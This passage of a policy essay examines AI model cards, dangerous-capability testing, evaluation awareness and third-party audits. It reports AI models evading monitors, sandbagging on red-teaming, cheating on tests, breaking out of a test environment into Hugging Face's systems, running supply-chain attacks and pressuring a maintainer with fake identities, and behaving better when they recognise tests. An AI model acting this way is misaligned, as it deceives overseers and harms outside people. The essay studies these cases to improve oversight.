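None of these scores helps if a card arrives after people have started using the model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a card. Fortune (2025) reported on April 9 that it was still missing, although Google had promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. Google said that it had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". It later published a short card, which an AI governance expert criticised as "meager", according to Fortune. British lawmakers also questioned the delay. Google's answer showed that it had all or most of the results at launch, but it apparently considered publishing them less urgent than releasing the model.

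Other companies did similar things that year. Meta released Llama 4 with a card of about the same length and no technical report. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, but its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated August 20. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1. It argued that the model was "not a frontier model" and that its reasoning models were more capable. This argument has some merit, since a weaker model adds little danger if the company has already documented a stronger one. But OpenAI decided for itself which products needed a report. California's law now takes that decision away from companies for any new model above the computing threshold.

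In 2026 the leading companies have mostly published on time, and dropping particular tests has been more common than publishing late. Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of AI research ability on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them. It plans to drop a test of whether models can design DNA that evades screening, because it doubts that a high score means the design would work in a laboratory. Both reasons are good. For models that don't advance the frontier, Anthropic may also skip uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.

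Anthropic may also spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold for a dangerous ability when it already has safeguards for that ability. This shortcut deserves more suspicion, because safeguards can fail and a thief who copied the model could remove them. Outsiders need to know what the model could do without them.

Companies also change cards after publication. Two days after releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic published a dated list of corrections, including fixes to figures labeled with the wrong model's name. OpenAI (2026) did much the same for GPT-6 Astra in September, when it updated some alignment tests and added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. A log like this is a good sign, because without one, a critic who quotes a card can't be sure that the next reader will find the same words.

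### Can a long card hide a weak argument?

Errors in a company's model documentation can go unnoticed, partly because few people will read it closely. Even *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a detailed review on LessWrong, concentrates on what had changed, because model cards now appear so often. A reviewer who reads only for changes will probably miss an assumption that was already wrong three cards ago.

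The usual reply is that outsiders can find errors only in what a company publishes. Anthropic's September card supports this. One of its tests, LinuxArena, measures how often a model can carry out a hidden task without a monitoring model noticing. Mythos 5.1 did between 1.6 and 2.1 times as well as the earlier Mythos Preview. Anthropic argued that this was less worrying than it looked because it had since switched to a stronger monitor. It also published each model's results against the monitor in use at the time. Mythos Preview had evaded the old monitor in 15% of attempts. Mythos 5.1 evaded the new one in 13.9% of attempts when it could reason before acting and in 22% when it could not, so oversight had got worse in one of the two settings. Anthropic concluded that the new model was not significantly more capable of undermining its oversight. Readers can dispute that conclusion only because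 Anthropic published the figures.

The dispute over how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research is similar. One of Anthropic's tests for dangerous acceleration is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress. In November, METR estimated the speed-up at about 1.9 times and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz therefore objected strongly when Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached that threshold. He could check the decision against the threshold only because Anthropic had published its definition.

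Publication helps much less when the problem is what the company chose to leave out. Many of Anthropic's own indicators of research acceleration are secret. METR has seen some of the hidden material while reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, but most readers never will. As an unusual check for the September card, Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, access to many internal discussions and asked whether the alignment chapter was a fair summary. The model found the chapter accurate and "unusually candid", but had reservations about selection because Anthropic had left out some known gaps in its testing and had mentioned two incidents only in aggregate. Anthropic replied that it could not describe the incidents without a third party's approval. Anthropic was right to publish the criticism, but a review by its own model cannot replace one by an outsider.

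On balance, the reply is stronger than the objection. A patient reader can correct a bad argument in a long card that may look sound in a short one. The sensible way to handle length is to put the main argument first and the evidence after it.

### Proposed reporting standards

A common standard would also help readers compare companies. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) complain in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* that developers often test different things, and that even when they report the same benchmark, they may use different versions, tools or settings. They wrote the paper just after OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all released models within about a week, which should have been an ideal time to compare them.

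STREAM is the most developed proposed standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published it in 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. A developer following it explains which threat a test is relevant to, how the test works and how graders score it, what the testers did to bring out the model's full ability, how the model and a human or other baseline performed, and how the results affected the company's conclusion. The standard includes a three-page template, so a company that has already done the testing should have little extra work to do.

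STREAM would address questions 2, 3 and 6 above most directly. A company using it properly would have to state what result would have changed its conclusion, which Mowshowitz found missing. STREAM would do little about internal use or late publication. McCaslin and colleagues also wrote it first for chemical and biological benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with scored answers. Anthropic's judgment on new biological weapons depended heavily on experts who worked with the model for hours and described where it fell short. A standards writer who adopts STREAM would need to extend it to such exercises, where the result is partly an expert's opinion and two experts may disagree as widely as Anthropic's chemists did.

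## Judging a company's safety tests

A company can report a test perfectly and still have run a poor one. Most tests for dangerous abilities follow the same sequence. The testers choose a harm, build a task that stands in for it, bring out everything the model can do, run enough trials, compare the results with a threshold, test the safeguards and decide what to do. A careless choice at any step can make a dangerous model look safe.

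### Choosing the harm and building the task

Testers have to choose between measuring what a model can do and measuring what it tends to do. In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR concentrated on ability because it thinks ability is currently the more important limit on the risk of a catastrophic loss of control. Testers also have to decide whether to look for harm caused by people using the model or by the model itself. OpenAI treats hackers who use GPT-6 Astra and unauthorised actions by Astra as separate dangers. These need separate tests, since a model that refuses every hacker's request might still break into a computer to finish an innocent task.

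A safety test should use tasks that resemble the harm without causing it and that the model has not seen before. OpenAI was concerned that Astra's exposure to old software flaws might have affected its scores, so it built a new test from flaws of the previous three months. Astra had scored 100% on the older benchmark, ExploitBench, and a perfect score can't show how far an ability extends. Realistic tasks can be expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes an evaluator who would have to buy information about unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

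Some test tasks are too hard to be useful. ExploitGym has 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there were 198 tasks that none of the company's models had solved before July 2026, and some tasks may have no known solution. An impossible task mostly measures how a model behaves when it is stuck, which is worth knowing but should be tested deliberately.

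### Bringing out full ability

Elicitation involves choosing the version of the model, its tools, how much computing it can use, and how much effort goes into prompting or retraining it. These choices can affect the result as much as the model itself does. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the usual cap on computing changed both the ability it measured and how fast the most advanced models seemed to be improving. Two honest testers can therefore report quite different abilities for the same model.

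Testers should normally remove the safeguards at this step. OpenAI has given outside testers in biology and cybersecurity versions of its models with and without safeguards. It went further with gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, by retraining the model to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few organisations outside the large AI companies could have repeated that experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods instead, and changed the final procedure in response to their advice.

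Drawing out a model's full ability takes time. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, it warned that it had tested the model for a relatively short time, using only simple software to run it as an agent. It expected that more effort would produce higher scores. A result obtained under those conditions is a minimum, not an estimate of the model's full ability.

A model may also hold back during tests. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that Astra underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. More computing power does not fix the problem. Access to the model's written reasoning can help, and OpenAI gives it to some assessors partly for this reason.

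### What to do about cheating

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much one scoring rule can matter. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without the usual restrictions, and access to the raw reasoning. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. As well as counting the cheating attempts as failures or as successes, METR tried discarding them, which gave a third estimate:

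| Treatment of cheating attempts | Task length at 50% success | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Each treatment can be defended. Counting cheating as failure is METR's usual method, and it makes sense if the question is whether the model can do the work. Counting it as success makes sense because finding a hole in a test is also a worrying ability. Discarding the attempts avoids choosing between the two, but it left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks. The resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work.

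METR therefore relied mostly on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. It also concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. This approach is reasonable, but it means that an independent test relied partly on the developer's own numbers. METR was right to publish all three estimates, because a company that published only the first would have badly misled its readers, even though the number was accurate.

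Other models cheat on tests as Sol does. AISI found cheating in all its tests of cyber ability, and The Decoder reports rates for five OpenAI and Anthropic models, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. A testing standard should require developers to choose in advance how to score runs that involve cheating, and to show how the result changes under the other scoring rules.

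### How many runs are enough

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* each time, and the runs are independent of each other. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

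After 300 test runs without a failure, a model's true failure rate could still be 1%. A model with that failure rate would pass a 300-run test about once in 20 attempts. If people gave it a million similar tasks a day, it would fail about 10,000 of them. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure.

Long tests are unaffordable to repeat millions of times. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes an AISI test in which the model broke into a simulated corporate network in all 12 attempts. The quickest attempt took more than five hours and about $50 of computing. At that price, 300 runs would cost $15,000, which is cheap for a frontier developer, but three million would cost $150 million. AISI has released a tool that keeps running tests where the results are uncertain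 and stops where they are stable. This saves money but doesn't solve the problem.

A reported failure rate of zero means little without the number of runs. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra exceeded its authorised scope in 0% of cases in a test it modelled on the Hugging Face incident. If there were no failures in 30 runs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 10%, compared with 0.1% for 3,000 runs.

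The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, which testers can't take for granted. In AISI's July 2026 test, one agent left messages and accounts on a public website, and later agents found and used them. Even if the runs are independent, three hundred runs of one scenario are weak evidence about a different scenario.

### Why evaluation awareness undermines a clean result

The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as in ordinary use. If it recognises a test and behaves better, the 3/*n* bound applies only to tests. Suppose it recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. Then only 30 of the 300 clean runs are evidence about ordinary use, and the bound rises from 1% to about 10%. If it recognises every test, there is no bound for ordinary use, however many runs there are. Testers rarely know how many tests a model recognised.

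Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that can deceive and can tell when it is being tested could appear harmless in tests and behave differently afterwards. Apollo's chief executive, Hobbhahn (2025), reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that this awareness had risen from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in an experimental model. Removing the awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding it reduced such behaviour. Some good test results are therefore partly due to the model's awareness that it is being tested.

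More realistic tests help, but disguising a test is hard. In April 2026 AISI described placing an agent in an isolated test environment with some countermeasures. The agent still identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible cheating and concealment somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed them and reported relevant incidents. A later model with far fewer visible faults could worry METR more, since it might have learned to hide them. Developers could fairly complain that they will be criticized whether or not their models show faults. METR answers that someone with deep access to the company's internal systems could tell whether a model had improved or had only become better at hiding its faults, while an ordinary test before release cannot.

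### Thresholds, safeguards and the decision

A single success in testing can show that a model has an ability, but no number of failures can prove that it doesn't. OpenAI didn't need a precise success rate to conclude that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It reached that conclusion partly because the model took control of a computer through its browser and, separately, gained full control of a well-protected operating system. A company that wants to show its model is below a threshold needs much more evidence, and it should explain how hard it tried to prove itself wrong.

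A model's risk to the public depends on its safeguards as well as its ability. In the test that GPT-6.2 Astra passed 12 times out of 12, AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. Thesis9 rightly says the result does not show that a user of the public version could break into a real company.

To find that out, testers have to switch the safeguards back on and attack them. They must choose how much time, skill and inside knowledge the attackers get, and a safeguard that withstands an afternoon of attacks may still fail within a month. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated method that breaks even the best-defended systems by producing universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests. AISI has also tested the monitors that companies use to catch misbehaviour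 by their own models.

The last step is to decide whether to continue, which a company can do before release. In August 2026, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stronger security requirements. This is better evidence of a serious process than a test result alone, because the company accepted a delay. A good protocol specifies in advance who can stop the work.

### Two tests by the UK institute

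AISI's July 2026 safety test was itself dangerous. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on two simulated networks. To measure the models' full ability, AISI gave the agents open internet access and disabled the developers' cyber filters. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

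Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The other five models didn't misbehave in any of their runs, but they had only 44 between them. With about nine runs each, a model that misbehaves more than a quarter of the time could still show no misbehavior.

The test design contributed to the behaviour. Faulty instructions led some agents to believe, wrongly, that they could not solve the task within its scope, and AISI had not told them to avoid deceiving people. But some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that decision soon enough. It stopped everything within an hour of its security alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. AISI now requires a specific reason for internet access and is adding live monitoring. Any law that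 requires dangerous-capability tests should also require containment.

AISI's next test of this behaviour, in September, was fully simulated. Other language models played the outside world, so nothing the tested model did could reach a real system (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). AISI asked each model only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, then watched for supply-chain attacks, which put malicious code into software that other people use. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gives a rate of 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never completed an attack, but it was tested on a smaller set of simulations.

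Small changes in the instructions had a large effect. In the ten scenarios most likely to produce attacks, Astra completed an attack in 26 of 50 runs. When AISI stated more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope, the figure fell to 4 of 49. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated that reply as consent, even after noting that no human had written it.

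OpenAI's own test ranked the two models the other way round. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorised scope in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Every attack that AISI counted was also outside the authorised scope, so the different definitions of failure can't explain the reversal. The scenarios, or how the models understood them, must have mattered. OpenAI based its test on an incident it had studied closely, so Astra's improved training may have worked best on similar situations. AISI warns that Astra may have recognised the simulation, which could explain some of its behaviour. Evaluation awareness can make a model look worse as well as better, because a model that believes it is in a simulation might attack more freely.

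A legislator who saw only OpenAI's figures would conclude that Astra was much safer than its predecessor, and one who saw only AISI's would conclude the opposite. Each test is informative about its own scenarios, but neither justifies a general claim about how often Astra exceeds its authority.

### When rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some safeguards for the other, and both published their findings that August.

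Each company found strengths and weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models in most respects, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted. In its tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

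A rival that tests a developer's models has expertise and computing power that few nonprofits can match. It can use tests that the developer did not design and may not have trained for, and it has a commercial reason to look hard for faults. But that commercial interest also makes its criticism suspect, and two companies that test each other may both hold back criticism. When OpenAI and a rival tested each other's models, OpenAI did not attempt exact comparisons because each company knew its own models much better than the other's.

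Access is a bigger limit, because a company will not readily show a competitor its training data, unreleased models or internal security. In this exercise both companies tested models that were already on sale, so the tests could not have prevented a bad release. Rivals can usefully check how a finished model behaves, but they are poorly placed to check how a company made it or uses it internally.

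### Would testing the final version have caught the Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were supposed to be working on ExploitGym broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The models were looking for answers to tasks they could not solve, and 93% of the tasks they discussed with each other were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. They gained nothing, because OpenAI's grader did not check the condition that some of them were trying to satisfy.

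The behaviour started during training in May, when agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for each other and one reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this late that month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected system and resumed testing. The agents soon re-established contact and entered Hugging Face's systems a few days later. OpenAI discovered the activity on July 19.

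Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a final version could not have caught this, because outside testers often receive a model shortly before its release, and this model was never going to be released. The argument also applies to other models, since a model can do serious damage inside a company long before the public sees it. Hobbhahn told Axios, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." The danger also depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model alone does not examine. Evaluation awareness further weakens tests done shortly before release.

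Apollo is right about the incident, although it has an interest in the conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator. Tests of the final version still had some value. METR had already found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often, and OpenAI later identified cheating as a main cause of the incident. Anyone who read METR's evaluation closely in June had reason to worry about running similar models on impossible tasks with weak containment.

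Earlier access might not have been enough either. OpenAI's own staff saw warning signs in May and June, but the people who led the response in early July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. An outsider could have missed the same signs, or noticed them but had no power to stop the work.

The case for testing during training also depends on whether problems are easier to find then. Apollo Research thinks this is likely for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, but says it is very uncertain. The incident offers some support. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had increased as training went on. But it used monitors it had improved after learning what to look for, so a tester in May would have found these problems harder to detect.

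AISI had already suggested in October 2024 that companies test a model when it exceeds the previous state of the art during training, after significant changes to a released system, and when outside developments make it more capable. The incident adds a strong reason to test a model before the company's own staff and automated systems start using it. For Astra, OpenAI introduced such a check, an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. Outsiders still have to rely on the company's account of how well it works, which is why Apollo wants embedded evaluators with the same access as employees.

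## Judging whether an external audit can be relied on

An embedded evaluator with an employee's access can examine much more than a model's behaviour. Whether anyone should rely on the result depends on what the evaluator set out to check and who controlled the terms of the evaluation. Readers can learn little about either from the word "audit", because people use it for almost any outside examination of an AI company.

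### Four kinds of outside check

| Kind of check | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | What can this model do, or tend to do, under these test conditions? | How the company trains, guards and uses its models |
| Review of a company's report | Does the evidence support the company's conclusion? | Whether the evidence is true and complete |
| Certification of management processes | Does the company have the procedures that a standard calls for, and follow them? | Whether those procedures make its models safe |
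| Full audit | Are the company's safety claims true, and do its systems and practices meet the relevant standards? | Depends on how deep the auditors go |

METR carried out a model evaluation when it estimated how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could finish, and a review when it read part of Anthropic's February risk report. Certification is common in information security, where assessors check companies against standards such as ISO 27001. A developer could hold that certificate and protect its models well but still train a dangerous one. The audit that Illinois will require falls between certification and a full audit, because it mainly checks whether a developer follows its own framework.

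The outside assessments that AI companies describe are mostly evaluations and reviews. OpenAI divides its outside work into independent evaluations, reviews of its methods, and probing by subject experts. The Frontier Model Forum wants third-party assessments to confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supplement a company's expertise. These are good reasons for an honest company to invite outsiders in, but a legislator also has to plan for a company that misjudges itself or lies.

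### What Brundage and colleagues propose

The fullest plan for such audits is the January 2026 paper *Frontier AI Auditing*. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, used to work at OpenAI and cofounded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in 2025. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes the institute as a nonprofit think tank that wants to make outside auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal". AVERI plans some pilot audits but doesn't intend to become a regular auditor. Its funders include the AI Underwriting Company and some current and former employees of frontier developers, and five AI companies have offered it free use of their models. The paper's many co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which would get some of the work if auditing spread. These ties are a reason to check closely the parts of the proposal that present existing practice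 favorably, though they don't make the proposal wrong.

Brundage and colleagues give the auditor of a frontier developer two tasks, verifying the company's claims about safety and security and measuring its products and conduct against relevant standards. Both tasks are necessary, and both require deep access to confidential information, under tight security. Verification alone is not enough if, for example, a company claims only that it thought about safety before a release, because an auditor could confirm this without learning anything useful.

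They set out eight principles:

1. **Risks.** Audits should cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI.
2. **The whole company.** Auditors should look at its models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.
3. **Levels of assurance.** Every audit should state how much confidence its findings deserve.
4. **Access.** Auditors need enough to reach a sound conclusion, under security that the company can accept.
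5. **Continuous monitoring.** A finding should lapse when the facts behind it change.
6. **Independent experts.** Auditors need deep expertise and no financial stake in the result.
7. **Rigour.** Audits should follow a standard process, but auditors should choose their own methods.
8. **Clarity.** Reports should give the scope, the assurance level, the conclusions and the reasons for them.

Auditing the whole company is the most demanding of these. It is meant to prevent what Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error", in which an auditor is right about one part but badly wrong about the whole. The auditor may examine the best-behaved model and miss a worse one. The Hugging Face incident fits this case because it was mostly the work of an unreleased research model. The company may also change a filter or add a tool after the tests. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous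 together. A thief may be able to reach the model's weights by another route even if the public product is secure.

### The four assurance levels

| Level | Length | Access | What auditors might be able to say | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, its written reasoning, safeguards on or off, a few internal documents | They found no glaring problem in this system | Abilities that are hard to bring out, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
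| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Several key systems, samples of logs, records of computing use, full safety cases, past incidents, interviews across the company | They repeated the company's tests, and it followed its own release process | Problems in areas they did not sample, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, with authority to examine any system or decision | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion among several parties |
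| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice, several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits even if it was trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4. AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms control treaties, and Brundage and colleagues think an agreement between the United States and China might need it. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of 2026. With enough early investment, they thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

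A high assurance level means that the auditors are confident in their findings, which may be unfavorable. An AAL-3 audit, for example, could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a developer is careless. A company that advertises the level of its audit without the findings therefore tells its customers very little about how safe it is.

AAL-1 probably shouldn't count as an audit, because auditors at that level largely take the company's statements at face value, which an audit is supposed to avoid. Brundage and colleagues admit that some other fields would not call this auditing. They are also inconsistent, writing that frontier AI auditing as they define it "does not yet exist" but counting METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's review was valuable, but "limited review" would be a more accurate name for it. Brundage and colleagues call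 their levels preliminary sketches, so a standards writer has room to change the labels.

Brundage and colleagues took a fairly bleak view of practice at the end of 2025. Most outside evaluators had the same access as any customer, and those given early access seldom had more than a few weeks and often had only days. Evaluators looked mainly at models and rarely at how companies made decisions. Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture. Embedded evaluators have since improved access at two companies.

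Besides the "auditor of auditors", their eight recommendations include an accreditation programme, independent analysis of audit quality, and legal protection for auditors who act in good faith. They want governments to settle quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks, and to require audits when buying AI, especially for health and defence. The last two recommendations are research on AAL-3 and AAL-4, and early trials of both. They discuss legally requiring all frontier developers to have audits, but don't commit to recommending it.

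### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed after an accounting scandal, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen about $25 million for audit work and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen risked losing both fees if it reported honestly. Such cases show that this conflict of interest exists, but not how often it changes an auditor's report.

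In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had required heavily polluting plants to hire outside auditors since 1996. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a fresh certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Most were textile plants, for which a proper audit cost around 40,000 rupees, yet the average price paid was about 24,000 rupees ($480). Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

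The researchers worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. About half kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
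- In the second year, they paid accurate auditors more than inaccurate ones.

Under the usual system, auditors falsely reported 28.8% of readings as within the legal limit. Under the reformed system, the rate was 23.4 percentage points lower, or about 5%. Readings under the usual system also clustered suspiciously just below the limit. For particulates, a form of air pollution, 73% of those auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with only 19% when the independent engineers measured the same plants.

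About six months after the last audit visit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the comparison group, mostly because of lower water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for some of that gap, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the worst polluters seem to have made most of the cuts while staying above it. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, so those plants had the most reason to cut pollution.

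### What carries over to AI, and what doesn't

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly on the plants they had been assigned than on the plants that had hired them. An auditor's reputation is therefore weak protection when the company being audited hires the auditor. Formal safeguards are weak protection too, since Gujarat already had certification, rotation and penalties for false reports. Proposals for AI audits rely heavily on the same measures. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the audit's result but lets the developer hire the auditor, so an auditor there who hopes for next year's contract will face much the same temptation to please the client as auditors in Gujarat did.

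An evaluator who takes no money from a developer can still be tempted to be lenient, because it needs the developer's permission to see the next model. Brundage and colleagues recognise this, and they want research on ways to pay auditors that don't depend on the company under audit, such as payment by insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or a levy on the industry. Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate findings, but only about the harms they cover, and some are trying to exclude AI from their policies altogether.

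An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, initially through the Frontier Model Forum. This resembles Gujarat's central pool. But as Duflo and colleagues point out, without random assignment, plants could still have shopped for a lenient auditor. Designers of an AI fund should therefore pay more attention to who picks the assessor than to the fund's size.

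Repeat visits could also be used to check AI audits. A second team with the same access could redo part of an audit, choosing the part itself and giving no warning. This would work well for checking facts, such as whether the company ran a test it reported or whether the audited model is the one customers use, but badly for checking judgments. Pollution can be measured against a legal limit, but two honest teams can reach opposite conclusions about a model, as AISI and OpenAI did about GPT-6 Astra. On such questions, paying auditors to agree with the second team would reward them for guessing its conclusions.

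Randomly assigning auditors would also be harder in AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, and any of them could take the same readings. AI evaluators are few and specialised, and it would make no sense to choose at random between an expert on scheming and an expert on viruses. A regulator, rather than the developer, could still choose from a shortlist of qualified teams.

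The biggest difference is enforcement. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's water and electricity, and about a tenth of the plants had lost a utility at least once in the year before the study. A dirty plant therefore had a lot to lose from an accurate report. California's maximum penalty of $1 million would matter little to a large AI developer, so better audits alone might make reports more accurate without changing companies' behaviour.

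The 28.8% figure is not evidence about AI. There is no sign that METR or Apollo makes up results, and their audits are more likely to fail by being too narrow in scope or too gently worded. The researchers tested Gujarat's reforms as a package, so no one can say which did the most. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped. A legislator who copied only the cheapest part of the package would not know whether it works on its own.

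A few simpler checks on independence don't depend on the evidence from Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors not own shares in the company they audit, and that audit firms avoid relying on one client for much of their income. Other fields often set the limit at 10% or 15% of fees, which is hard to meet when there are so few frontier developers. Apollo Research excludes any employee with a financial interest in a company from its evaluation of that company.

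### What the auditor may see, and who sets the scope

Auditors with "black-box" access can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. "Grey-box" access adds, for example, the model's written reasoning, and "white-box" access includes the weights. None of these covers documents, logs, training data or interviews, which auditors need most to learn how a company behaves. Apollo Research also wants outsiders to examine training runs, including intermediate versions of the model, the reward signals, and how the developer responded to warning signs. AI companies reasonably worry about theft. Auditors can address this concern by working on the company's premises, using its laptops, or dividing the most sensitive material among several people.

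If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as is established practice in other fields. An evaluator can also decline to give an opinion, as Apollo Research did for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Someone who reads only that Apollo examined the model could easily mistake the examination for approval.

A company that hides nothing can still control an audit by choosing the questions. The auditor should be able to add questions during the work, and should write down the main questions and the measures of success before seeing any results. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) starts from specific claims that the evaluator assesses and reports on publicly. This is sensible because readers can see which claims have support. But a company may never make the claim that most needs checking,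 so the auditor also needs a standard that someone else wrote.

AEF-1 is an early attempt at a standard for evaluators, published by the AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include METR, SecureBio and AVERI. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, evaluators' payment must not depend on the result, and evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest and be free to choose their methods and criteria for success. An assessment should also state who did the work, what they examined, and what limits they faced on access and publication. These are good minimum terms, but they still let a developer pick its evaluator. Brundage, whose staff helped write AEF-1, calls it a "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed gold one.

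### Who may publish, and what follows a bad finding

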